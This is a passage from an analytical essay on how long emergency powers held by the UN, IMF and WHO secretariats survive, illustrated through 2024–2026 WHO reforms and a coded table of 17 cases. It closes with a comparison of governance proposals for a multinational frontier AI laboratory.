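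Member states did not change the Director-General's freedom to overrule the committee, although they were negotiating in the two years after the mpox declaration. They required the Director-General to tell all states who sits on the committee, which the WHO was already doing, and to give them the evidence behind temporary recommendations.

The new committee of states, whose first meeting began on 31 August 2026, could become a stronger check on the secretariat. That day Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, a briefing for the advocacy group Third World Network, argued that the committee's draft rules would weaken states' oversight of the secretariat. They campaign for developing countries' interests, but the dispute is substantive, because a committee set up to exchange good practice would not have to ask the secretariat difficult questions.

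### Eleven rejections

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The South Centre (2025), a research organization of developing countries, explains that changes to the regulations bind every state that does not object by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

Eleven states objected to the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, so they may well withdraw their objections. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political reasons, mainly fear that the rules would interfere with national sovereignty. ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), which summarizes a Reuters report, dates the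 American rejection to 18 July, a day before the deadline. The Republican administration was rejecting the result of a process that a Democratic administration had started.

The earlier regulations still apply to these eleven states, according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. This has limited effect on emergency declarations, because every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC, and a state that does not recognize the higher level keeps its existing duties under the lower one.

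### The Pandemic Agreement

The second negotiation was over a treaty. Farhatiar (2024), in *The World Health Organization in Crisis*, argues from speeches and policy documents that Tedros presented COVID-19 as a threat to global security and so justified both a treaty and wider authority for the WHO. Tedros did campaign for a treaty, but Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, had publicly proposed it in 2020, and more than twenty heads of state and government signed a joint appeal with Tedros in March 2021. His speeches can show how he argued for a treaty but not whether he persuaded governments to want one, and the treaty they wrote openly expresses distrust of his office.

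The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. One clause provides that nothing in the agreement gives the secretariat, including the Director-General, authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. Under the same clause, the secretariat cannot require states to take particular measures, such as travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns.

The clause did not reduce the secretariat's powers, because the WHO could not order lockdowns before 2025 either. Negotiators wrote it largely to answer claims, common in several countries, that the treaty would let the WHO order them. The South Centre calls such claims "deliberate misinformation about WHO overreach". The clause may still constrain the secretariat by making it harder to read a power to issue orders into the treaty. The secretariat has often relied on broad readings of the WHO's general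 purposes, as it did with the SARS travel warnings.

The agreement is not yet in force, and countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, the hardest part, which governments left unsettled. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO to distribute, with a target of 20 percent of their production during a pandemic emergency. If the system works, the secretariat will have a claim on supplies in the next pandemic that it does not have to buy on the open market, which COVAX lacked.

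Negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. According to another Third World Network briefing, Ramakrishnan's *WHO* (2026), they were still discussing in September what states must do when they detect a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and to whom an advisory group should report. Two weeks of talks in Geneva ended on 13 November without a final text. According to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said there had been considerable progress on access and benefits. Governments now aim to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 states must ratify the agreement.

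Few governments openly oppose this work. Only three members voted against the political declaration on pandemics that the UN General Assembly adopted in October 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). Such a declaration is easy to support, however, and the annex talks show how much harder it is for the same governments to agree on obligations.

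### Ebola in May 2026

When a rare type of Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and reached Uganda, Tedros went further than he had in 2022. On 17 May 2026 he declared a PHEIC before the Emergency Committee had met. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said no Director-General had done this before. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus had moved very fast, whereas in 2014 Margaret Chan had taken months to declare an emergency over Ebola. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri, and two confirmed cases in Uganda's capital, the first of them reported on 15 May. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola, and the number of positive tests suggested a much larger outbreak than doctors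 had found.

The legal basis is open to dispute. Tedros relied on a paragraph of Article 12 that dates from 2005. It requires a Director-General who thinks there is an emergency to consult the affected states about this "preliminary determination" and, if they agree, to ask the committee which measures to recommend. But another paragraph of the same article requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice when deciding whether there is an emergency. Tedros had consulted both governments, so the episode does not show that he would have acted so quickly against their wishes.

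He also ruled out a pandemic emergency, the first time a Director-General had to consider the new level. This fits badly with the emergency trap, since a leader who wanted to raise alarm could at least have left the question open. The PHEIC was still in force after the committee's second meeting, which WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) dates to 18 August.

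WHO's speed did not make governments more likely to follow its advice. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records that Tedros did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travelers from the two countries. An analysis on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog nevertheless found that states clearly tended to impose disproportionate measures without scientific support, much as they had in 2014 and 2020.

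### Withdrawals, cuts and earmarked money

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. The United States had been the largest contributor, providing roughly 18 percent of the WHO's funding. Its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. Argentina's government announced in February 2025 that it would leave too.

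The order accused the WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and of failing to show independence from its members' political influence, a complaint mainly about China. Six months later, the same administration rejected the amendments as a threat to national sovereignty. It wanted a secretariat that would stand up to China but place no new obligations on the United States. The withdrawal was part of a broader retreat from international organizations and foreign aid, so it cannot simply count as punishment for the WHO's use of its emergency powers.

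| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the WHO's main programs, 2026 and 2027 | $5.3 billion proposed | $4.2 billion approved in May 2025 |
| Staff | 9,401 in January 2025 | A projected 2,371 fewer by June 2026 |
| Senior management team at headquarters | 14 | 7 |
| Departments at headquarters | 76 | 34 |

A secretariat's freedom also depends on how tightly donors restrict its spending. In 2020 and 2021, dues supplied less than a fifth of the WHO's income, and donors earmarked 88 percent of the voluntary contributions that made up most of the rest. Donors had therefore already decided how the WHO would use roughly three-quarters of its money, so the Director-General could freely redirect only a small part of the budget during the pandemic.

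In 2022, WHO members agreed to raise dues in stages until they cover half of the core budget, and they approved increases of 20 percent in 2023 and again in 2025. The second increase was meant to bring in about $90 million a year, less than the roughly $130 million a year the United States used to owe.

The 2026 Ebola response shows how little the Director-General can do with money under his own control. By 20 May he had released $3.9 million from the contingency fund that members created after the 2014 epidemic. Two weeks later, WHO (2026) and its African partner asked for $518 million for a six-month plan. Although the $3.9 million was only an initial payment and the $518 million covers many countries and organizations, the Director-General could pay for less than 1 percent of the plan at the start without asking anyone.

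### Emergencies declared in Addis Ababa

The WHO is no longer the only body that declares international health emergencies. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of continental security". It first did so on 13 August 2024, over a new wave of mpox. Tedros declared a PHEIC the next day, on the advice of his committee. Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* calls the African declaration a significant moment and summarizes an essay by the legal scholar Roojin Habibi, who thinks such alerts could make Africa more self-reliant but also sees possible pitfalls in a fragmented system.

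In 2026 the order was reversed, and Africa CDC declared its emergency over Ebola on 18 May, a day after the WHO, as Xinhua's *Africa CDC Declares Ebola Outbreak Public Health Emergency Of Continental Security* reported. In its announcement, Africa CDC cited its own statute and the recommendation of its own expert group, not the WHO's decision. The European Commission can also recognize a health emergency within the EU, under a regulation the EU adopted in 2022.

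COVID-19 helped to bring about both changes. African governments had waited a long time for vaccines, and the African Union gave Africa CDC more autonomy in 2022. Some of the emergency discretion the pandemic created therefore went to other organizations, which a study of the WHO alone would miss. It is less clear whether this weakens the Director-General. A second body that can warn of outbreaks makes it harder for the WHO to stay silent and gives it a partner with better access to African governments, as the joint Ebola plan suggests. But it also competes with the WHO for attention and money. The mpox declarations of 2024 do not prove that Africa CDC forced the WHO to act, since Tedros had announced several days before them that he would convene his committee.

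### More discretion, less autonomy?

The WHO's powers have arguably become hollow. Its Director-General can declare two levels of emergency, but governments close their borders against his advice and refuse him data. The organization lost its largest contributor and about a quarter of its staff within 18 months. The treaty meant to strengthen the WHO includes a clause stating what its secretariat may not do. On this reading, members have freely granted titles and duties, which take little power from them, but have kept control of money and enforcement.

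Tedros's actions support the opposite view. He overruled his committee in 2022 and acted before it met in 2026, and nobody has stopped him or taken away the power. The American departure may also free the secretariat in some respects, because a government that has left can no longer threaten to withhold its dues, as the United States did in 1989 over Palestinian membership. As dues replace earmarked donations, the Director-General should also gain more say over spending.

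Both arguments are partly right because they concern different decisions. The Director-General has become more independent in deciding when to warn of a health emergency, which takes little money and needs no one's permission. He has probably become less independent in organizing the response, which takes money and staff. The American departure is unlikely to restore that independence soon, because the WHO now depends more on its remaining large donors. Most of the growth in his discretion came from using rules written in 2005 more boldly, rather than from new formal powers. The 2024 amendments added a label and several duties.

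| Power or role | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Declaring a PHEIC against the committee's majority | Established by one use in 2022; members left it unchanged in 2024 |
| Declaring a PHEIC before the committee meets | Used once, in 2026; too recent to classify |
| Announcing a pandemic | Improvised in March 2020; codified with limits in 2024 |
| Coordinating supplies | COVAX lapsed in 2023; the role was codified with limits in 2024 |
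| Distributing a reserved share of vaccines | Agreed in principle; depends on the unfinished annex |

The changes to the WHO's formal powers are best described as codification with limits. Permanent rules now allow the Director-General to do a few things that had no clear legal basis in 2019, subject to definitions, disclosure and a new committee of states. Meanwhile, the WHO's funding and staff shrank, and it is not yet clear whether that loss will last. Within a few years, it should be clearer whether the next Director-General, due to take office in August 2027, also acts without waiting for the committee, and whether the seven governments that blamed parliamentary procedure accept the amendments.

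## What the cases and the wider data show together

Member states left in place most of the emergency powers that secretariats at the UN, the IMF and the WHO used over seven decades, though the exact share depends heavily on how one codes a few doubtful cases. The table below lists 17 powers that a secretariat first used, or first used in a new way, during an emergency at least two years ago. It leaves out three changes described earlier: the WHO's post-Ebola powers of 2015 and 2016, which nobody had used during the epidemic; the IMF's waivers of the 1990s, which mainly served large shareholders; and Tedros's declaration before his committee met in 2026, which is too recent.

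| Organization | Crisis and power | Origin | Leading states at the time | How members saw the results | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Suez, 1956: commanding a force from day to day | Granted | United States for; Britain and France against at first | Success | Lasted as a practice |
| UN | Suez, 1956: agreeing to end a force | Granted | The same | Failure, after 1967 | Rolled back in 1973 |
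| UN refugee agency | Hungary, 1956: helping people the 1951 convention seemed to exclude | Granted, on the office's own reading | Western states for | Success | Lasted, codified with limits |
| UN | Congo, 1960: settling political questions by interpreting a vague mandate | Granted | United States for; Soviet Union soon against | Failure | Rolled back from 1961 |
| IMF | Debt crisis, 1982: making banks promise new loans | Seized | US Federal Reserve for | Success | Lasted, codified with limits; optional from 1989 |
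| IMF | Debt crisis, 1986: lending to countries behind on payments to banks | Granted | Divided until 1989 | No clear verdict | Lasted, codified with limits |
| IMF | Crises of 1995 to 2001: very large loans | Granted | United States for; some Europeans uneasy | Mixed | Lasted, codified with limits |
| IMF | Greece, 2010: large loans despite doubtful debt | Granted | Euro-area governments for | Failure | Rolled back in 2016 |
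| IMF | COVID-19, 2020: larger emergency loans | Granted, with end dates | No strong opposition | No clear verdict | Lapsed, except one limit renewed until 2028 |
| IMF | Food prices, 2022: special loan window | Granted, with an end date | No strong opposition | Little used | Lapsed in 2024 |
| IMF | War in Ukraine, 2023: lending under exceptional uncertainty | Granted | Large members for | Too early to judge | Lasted, with limits |
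| IMF | Shocks of 2020 to 2023: higher limits on ordinary loans | Granted, with an end date | No strong opposition | No clear verdict | Lasted, codified in 2024 |
| WHO | SARS, 2003: warning travelers without the states' consent | Seized | Most for; China and Canada against | Success | Lasted, codified with limits |
| WHO | Swine flu, 2009: using a secret committee and an alert scale that triggered vaccine contracts | Granted | Most followed the alert, then complained | Failure | Rolled back from 2010 to 2013 |
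| WHO | COVID-19, 2020: announcing a pandemic | Seized | No strong opposition | Mixed | Lasted, codified with limits |
| WHO | COVID-19, 2020: coordinating medical supplies | Granted | G20 for | Mixed | COVAX lapsed; the role lasted, codified with limits |
| WHO | Mpox, 2022: overruling the Emergency Committee | Granted in 2005 | No strong opposition | Disputed | Lasted as a practice, used once |

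Eleven of the 17 powers lasted, or 65 percent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be much lower or higher, and the exact 95 percent binomial confidence interval runs from 38 to 86 percent. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes the cases are independent and these 17 powers come from only about a dozen crises.

How the cases are coded matters even more than how many there are. Six of the 11 expansions coded as surviving are open to doubt. IMF management stopped needing the banks' promises after 1989, and the pandemic announcement became a label that confers no powers. COVAX, the largest part of the WHO's supply role, has closed. Tedros has overruled his committee only once. The IMF's policy on countries at war is less than four years old, and its higher general limits partly made up for growth in prices and trade. Two of the six expansions coded as ended are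 also doubtful, because the WHO can still declare emergencies as it did in 2009 and one of the IMF's pandemic limits is still in force.

| Way of counting | Powers that lasted | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding used in the table | 11 of 17 | 65 percent | 38 to 86 percent |
| Six doubtful survivors counted as ended | 5 of 17 | 29 percent | 10 to 56 percent |
| Two doubtful endings counted as lasting | 13 of 17 | 76 percent | 50 to 93 percent |
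| Only powers from before 2015 | 6 of 10 | 60 percent | 26 to 88 percent |

Lasting expansion is therefore common among well-known cases, but nobody can tell from them whether it is the usual result.

### Results, origin and support

Of the factors in the table, how members saw the results best separates the powers that lasted from those that did not. All four powers that members associated with success lasted, and members rolled back all four that they associated with failure. If members' views of the results made no difference, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 70.

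The pattern is probably real, but weaker than it looks. People who know that a power survived may remember the crisis more favorably. The Congo could count as a mixed result, since Katanga's secession ended in 1963 and the country stayed united. If the WHO's 2009 powers count as surviving, the probability of such a division arising by chance rises to one in 14.

In the other nine cases, members reached no clear verdict on the results. Seven of those powers lasted, and the two that lapsed both had end dates. Members who are neither impressed nor angry seem to leave a power in place, more from inertia than persuasion, unless the rules force them to decide again.

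All three seized powers lasted, compared with eight of the 14 granted ones. This is weak evidence that secretariats do better by acting before they ask permission, because three powers picked at random from the 17 would all have lasted about a quarter of the time. Seized powers that came to nothing are also easy to overlook. After their unauthorized cholera announcement in 1970, the WHO's staff made no similar announcement until SARS, and protests stopped the WTO's judges from using the procedure they had published in 2000. With these two included, three of five seized powers lasted, almost the same share as for granted ones.

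At least one leading member state supported or went along with nearly every power in the table at the time, including all four that members later rolled back. Such support may well be necessary for a secretariat to use emergency powers at all, as Kreuder-Sonnen argues, but it did not prevent those four rollbacks.

### The Security Council and the Troika

Kreuder-Sonnen's cases outside the WHO make emergency powers look more durable, but they are mostly about power that strong states used themselves or had officials use for them. The best example is the Security Council's counter-terrorism legislation. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 without a public debate. Colombia then had a seat on the Council, and its deputy ambassador, Andrés Franco, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The resolution imposed the rules of a treaty on all states, though only a minority had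 joined it.

More governments objected when the Council prepared to legislate again in 2004. Brazil, India, Pakistan and other states, most of them non-aligned, argued that the Charter didn't authorize the Council to legislate and that the same body should not both make rules and enforce them. They won a few changes in wording. In 2014, when the Council legislated on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, hardly any government complained. The Council kept this power, but the permanent members hold it, and they gave up little to comply. Weaker Western democracies had to tighten their security laws in ways that eroded constitutional rights. The consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used the Council's rules to suppress domestic opposition.

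By contrast, the Security Council's power over its sanctions lists was partly rolled back. At first only a few non-governmental organizations campaigned for the people listed. Kreuder-Sonnen, in his article for E-International Relations, describes how sympathetic governments, lawyers and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe then joined them. The 2008 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice gave the campaign legal force, because European governments could no longer simply apply the sanctions as the Security Council ordered. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its list of al-Qaida suspects. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the Security Council's sanctions committee unanimously disagrees or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. The rollback took some discretion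 away from states and gave it to an independent official.

The Troika shows how officials can gain great power over some governments while serving others. Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed emergency loans and had to accept detailed programs covering health care, education and labor law. In 2015 the lenders required Greece to clear economic legislation with the Troika before passing it. Kreuder-Sonnen describes this as an informal delegation by the governments that funded the loans, led by Germany. The Troika's staff had their own views and some choice over measures, but the creditor governments wanted austerity and let the staff demand it.

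Writing in 2019, he thought the arrangement was on its way to becoming permanent. A treaty amendment adopted in 2011 did make part of it permanent by allowing a standing rescue fund and requiring strict conditions for its loans. But this legal basis for another Troika outlasted the Troika's influence over any particular country. Greece left its last program in August 2018, and the closer supervision that followed ended in August 2022.

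These cases are good evidence that crises can enlarge an international organization's authority. But they do not belong in the count of 17, because power held by the United States or Germany is not evidence about secretariats.

In *International organisations and crisis management*, Eva-Karin Olsson and Bertjan Verbeek (2018) looked at secretariats more directly, comparing the WHO's response to SARS, the European Commission's handling of BSE (mad cow disease), and the UN refugee agency's work in Africa's Great Lakes region after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. They found that time pressure affected how independently staff could act, but they found no clear link between that independence and the legal rules in place before the crisis.

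Urgency could plausibly have mattered in these cases. The Commission banned exports of British beef in March 1996, a week after the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal brain disease in people. In July 1994, hundreds of thousands of Rwandans crossed into Zaire within days. When governments then failed to provide a force to police the refugee camps, the refugee agency paid Zairian soldiers to do it.

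The finding about legal rules is consistent with the similar survival rates of granted and seized powers. But the study concerns independence during a crisis, which may not last. For example, after the BSE crisis, the EU moved scientific risk assessment from the Commission to a separate food safety authority, set up in 2002.

### Seventy-five organizations in one crisis

Three or four chosen cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to any expansion. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, came closer by using the websites of 75 major organizations to code what each did between March and June 2020. They scored each response from zero (no reaction) to five (new tasks and new policy instruments).

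| Response in spring 2020 | Organizations | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks or new instruments | 18 | 24 percent | The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe began to provide humanitarian aid |
| Existing tasks and instruments | 35 | 47 percent | The World Trade Organization published some trade statistics |
| Statements only, or nothing | 22 | 29 percent | The International Whaling Commission did not respond |

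Some of the inactive organizations had no reason to respond, but others did. A monetary union of central African states issued only a statement, although the pandemic had hit its field directly. In May 2020, only about half of all international mail was reaching its destination, yet the Universal Postal Union mostly offered analysis, advice and a few small projects. Even in one of the largest crises since 1945, three-quarters of the organizations stayed within their existing roles.

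Large staffs made expansion more likely. An organization with ten times as many staff was about 1.6 times as likely to respond in some way. How much authority members had formally delegated made no detectable difference, and neither did the political experience of the organization's head or having both the United States and China as members. There was weaker evidence that it helped if the secretariat or an executive body could put proposals on the agenda. The budget mattered in only one version of the analysis, and Debre and Dijkstra had exact budget figures for just 46 of the organizations.

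A large staff has more expertise and can spare people to work on a crisis. It can also run a better website, which may have inflated the result. More importantly, the data end in June 2020. Debre and Dijkstra assume that early responses set the path for later ones, but two of their boldest examples were temporary. The WHO's largest supply project closed in 2023, and EU law required the 750-billion-euro recovery fund to make its last payments by the end of 2026. The study measures how often organizations try to expand, while the 17 cases show what later happens to some of these attempts.

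Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of how much the famous cases can mislead. If 24 percent of organizations expand in a crisis and 65 percent of expansions last, about 16 percent of organizations would end up with a lasting expansion. The figure ranges from 7 percent with the table's strictest codings to 18 percent with its most generous. The two rates come from different samples and define expansion differently, so this is only an illustration. It still shows that most expansions could last even though most organizations gain nothing lasting from a crisis.

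### Formal powers and practical independence

A power can last without making the secretariat more independent. Among the 11 powers that lasted, perhaps four clearly gave the secretariat's own judgment more influence. WHO Directors-General can warn of an outbreak over a government's objections, and Tedros was able to overrule his committee. The refugee agency could help groups that governments had not foreseen in 1951. The IMF's management can negotiate larger loans without consulting the Board early. In the other seven cases, the staff gained a role but depended on others to use it. UN commanders need troops and a mandate that the Council keeps renewing, and the IMF needs creditors' assurances before it can lend to a country at war.

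Heldt and Schmidtke show that formal rules are a poor measure of practical strength. Their data cover the IMF, the WHO, the World Bank, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency), the European institutions and the world trade body, from each organization's founding to 2015. The period includes the debt crisis, SARS and the financial crisis of 2008, yet the rules on recruiting staff and raising money hardly changed. One of the few exceptions came in 1962, when the IMF gained the right to borrow from members beyond their regular subscriptions.

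Resources varied far more than formal rights. UNESCO and the WHO have always had wide formal rights to raise money, but their incomes stayed small next to those of the World Bank and the IMF. UNESCO grew from 600 permanent staff at its start to 1,734 in 2015, while the World Bank grew from 72 to more than 15,000. Heldt and Schmidtke did not test whether crises caused any of these changes.

A newer study, *Good Crises Wasted?* by Heerma van Voss and Lenz, does test this. It follows the budgets and staff of three global organizations that deal with health, finance and nuclear safety, from their founding until 2020. After a crisis in an organization's field, its core budget and staff grew more slowly than usual. The effect was largest after three to five years, when budget growth was one to two percentage points a year lower. For example, a $100 million budget that grew by 2.5 percent a year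 instead of 4 percent would reach $113 million after five years instead of $122 million.

Governments of countries hit hard by an epidemic gave the WHO more at first, but mostly as earmarked contributions, and the increase faded after about two years. Earmarked money ties an organization to the themes, countries or projects that donors choose, as Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya explain in *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations*. A secretariat can therefore have more money but less independence in the year after a crisis, then lose the extra money a few years later.

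The results come from only three organizations, and budget growth can also slow for reasons other than crises. Funding since COVID-19 loosely fits the pattern. According to the OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*, core funding recovered for a time after the pandemic, and total contributions reached a record $107.6 billion in 2023. They fell to $91.3 billion in 2024 as donor governments faced fiscal and political pressure at home that may have had little to do with how the organizations had handled the pandemic.

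The WHO is a partial exception. In 2022, during the pandemic, its members set out to raise their dues from $957 million to $2.18 billion per two-year budget by 2028–2029. The Devex opinion piece *Don't panic, history shows development orgs can survive budget cuts* called the target unattainable after the United States decided to leave, but members have since approved a second increase.

### When staff act against their members' wishes

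Research on agency slack measures practical independence more directly, but its method is awkward. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022), Heldt, Mello and colleagues studied 16 UN bodies, one of them at two different times. Because slack is hard to observe, they inferred it from four possible reactions by members: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget or cutting the staff.

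The study found slack in 11 of the 17 cases and used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions, to explain it. Two combinations accounted for nine of the 11 cases, and in both the secretariat controlled recruitment and promotion. In the first, it also gave outside groups wide access, and in the second it had a vague mandate and spread authority among its departments. By the study's coding, slack occurred in ten of the 11 cases where the staffing rules favored the secretariat and in only one of the six where they favored the members.

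Two organizations were exceptions. The Food and Agriculture Organization controlled its own hiring but showed little slack, probably because it used many short contracts and had a narrow mandate. At the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, donors strongly influenced staffing through earmarked money, yet members still reacted as if the staff had escaped control. The office was formed from two agencies that never fully merged, so its managers could easily shift blame.

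The study supports the view that staffing rules matter, but it cannot show whether crises make secretariats more independent, because it did not test the effect of crises. Its measure would miss the SARS warnings, the clearest case of a secretariat seizing power, because most members approved of them. It would also make staff look disobedient when a government cuts its contribution for domestic reasons. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and checked their coding against other reports.

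Members may detect slack but be unable to end it. *Regaining control of errant agents?*, a comparison of the European Commission and the WHO, argues that their ability to do so depends on how they monitor the staff, how fragmented the organization is and whether they can credibly threaten sanctions. By this reasoning, the WHO's semi-independent regional offices make it harder to control than the IMF, where a single board meets several times a week.

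### Crises that nobody remembers

Scholars study SARS and the Congo crisis because something dramatic happened in both. They have much less reason to write about a crisis in which a secretariat asked for no new powers, or used one once and gave it up. As a result, histories of emergency powers overrepresent expansions, especially those that lasted.

The three organizations followed here also had such crises. The WHO's committee met repeatedly over MERS and twice over yellow fever without an emergency declaration. Neither episode is among the 17 cases, because no new power came into use. A fair test would start with a list of crises drawn up without knowing how they ended, then record whether the secretariat gained anything from each and for how long.

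Even such a list would miss some changes. *From the bottom up*, a study of crisis management by frontline staff, argues that officials in the field may alter policy by improvising, and that researchers still know little about the effects. When an office quietly begins to interpret its instructions more freely, there is no resolution to count. This bias works in the opposite direction, since it hides gains in practical independence.

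Short follow-up also overstates how many powers last. A check after five years would have counted both the Secretary-General's freedom to end a peacekeeping force and the IMF's systemic exemption as survivors, though neither lasted. Seven of the 17 powers date from 2020 or later, and five of these count as lasting so far. The ten older cases have a slightly lower survival rate, but they are too few for the difference to be meaningful.

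### How the theories fare

The proportionality theory fits the outcomes best. It correctly predicts the four successes and, with some allowance for swine flu, the four failures. It also explains why the Security Council kept its power to legislate but had to accept limits on its sanctions lists. It is less useful for the nine cases without a clear verdict, in which few people outside the organization argued about the power, and it explains little about who controls a power that survives. The theory fits partly because Kreuder-Sonnen developed it with some of the same cases in mind, so the UN and IMF cases from before 2001 test it more fairly than SARS or swine flu.

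The domestic ratchet theory explains failures poorly, since members reversed more than it suggests they would. But it predicts only that some power will remain, and some did, as with the IMF's rules on doubtful debt after 2016. The seven powers that survived without a clear verdict also seem to have lasted through habit and inertia. The theory's main weakness is that staff and money tend to grow more slowly after a crisis.

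Principal-agent theory explains the means of control better than it explains the outcome. IMF lending rules, which a majority of the Board can change, have been adopted and dropped quickly, while the WHO's treaty-like regulations have lasted. The study of UN bodies supports the theory's emphasis on staffing rules. But in 2014 the IMF's own staff proposed giving up the exemption, which does not fit the theory's assumption that officials want more room to act.

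The idea of authority leaps explains the Security Council's legislation and SARS well, but it overstates how much protection powerful supporters provide. The permanent members wanted to keep the sanctions lists as they were and failed. The exemption for Greece disappeared within six years despite the euro area's weight on the IMF's Board.

Stone's theory of informal governance best explains whose judgment counted. It fits the IMF in the 1990s, the Troika and most of the cases in which a secretariat gained a role but little independence. It fits the WHO less well, because issuing a warning takes almost no resources and even a great power would find it hard to undo one. The theory also implies that the ordinary rules return after each crisis, which did not always happen. In 2002, for example, the IMF wrote its practice of making very large loans into its policy.

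Most of the cases do not distinguish between the two theories that do best, because powerful states usually turned against a secretariat's power at about the time it began to look like a failure. A clearer test would be a secretariat power that had plainly failed but that the leading states still wanted. The sanctions lists come closest, and their critics won, but the power belonged to states rather than to a secretariat. The critics also had the support of a court, while few people who object to a decision by the IMF's management or a WHO Director-General can take it to one.

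## What the record predicts for the management of a multinational AI laboratory

No multinational laboratory has yet built frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) under managers with emergency powers, so any prediction about one rests on analogy with organizations such as the WHO and the IMF.

The nearest candidate for a multinational AI laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research lab that seven EU governments and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, about as much as 11,400 chips running continuously. The lab will become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that EU law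 requires to have an assembly of members and a director. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Two other plans from autumn 2026 are less relevant than they sound. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) describes a joint project of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the French AI company Mistral, but their model would learn from simulated particle collisions. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body would inspect other organizations' laboratories rather than run its own.

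### Who could act in an emergency

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the most sweeping proposal. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Under their proposed treaty, one highly secure laboratory would do all the world's advanced AI development and every rival project would be illegal. They want "methods in place to abort training" if a model shows signs of dangerous capabilities, and would have the laboratory stop building if it could not prove its systems safe. But they name no director and no voting rule, so it is unclear who would order training to stop or who could reverse that order.

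*Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, comes a little closer. It proposes that work at MAGIC go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it is safe and beneficial. That rule covers starting work, but in an emergency somebody has to stop work that already has permission, possibly overnight, when world leaders are hard to assemble.

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several plans for a large public laboratory. Euractiv reported in July 2024 that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had signaled support for a €100 billion version. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which cites that report, proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. At CERN, a council in which each member state has one vote decides policy, and a Director-General runs the laboratory. The founding convention requires CERN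 to make its results generally available, so a director who cut members off from a dangerous model would be departing from CERN's example. A "CERN for AI" would therefore need its own emergency rules.

Forethought, a research organization concerned with the transition to advanced AI, prefers the example of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains that COMSAT, a private company created under US law, managed the network. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, which could break a deadlock but did not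 let COMSAT act alone.

Intelsat's founders had signed only interim agreements, which were quicker to negotiate, and the United States had promised to renegotiate them later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40 percent and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979. COMSAT lost this role in a scheduled renegotiation even though it had the strongest member's backing and had managed the network successfully, covering every continent by 1969. At the UN, the IMF and the WHO, by contrast, every emergency power that members considered a success lasted.

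MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. Nine founding states would pay one or more companies to build AGI and would ban large training runs elsewhere. Votes would be based on investment, and the United States would hold 52 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

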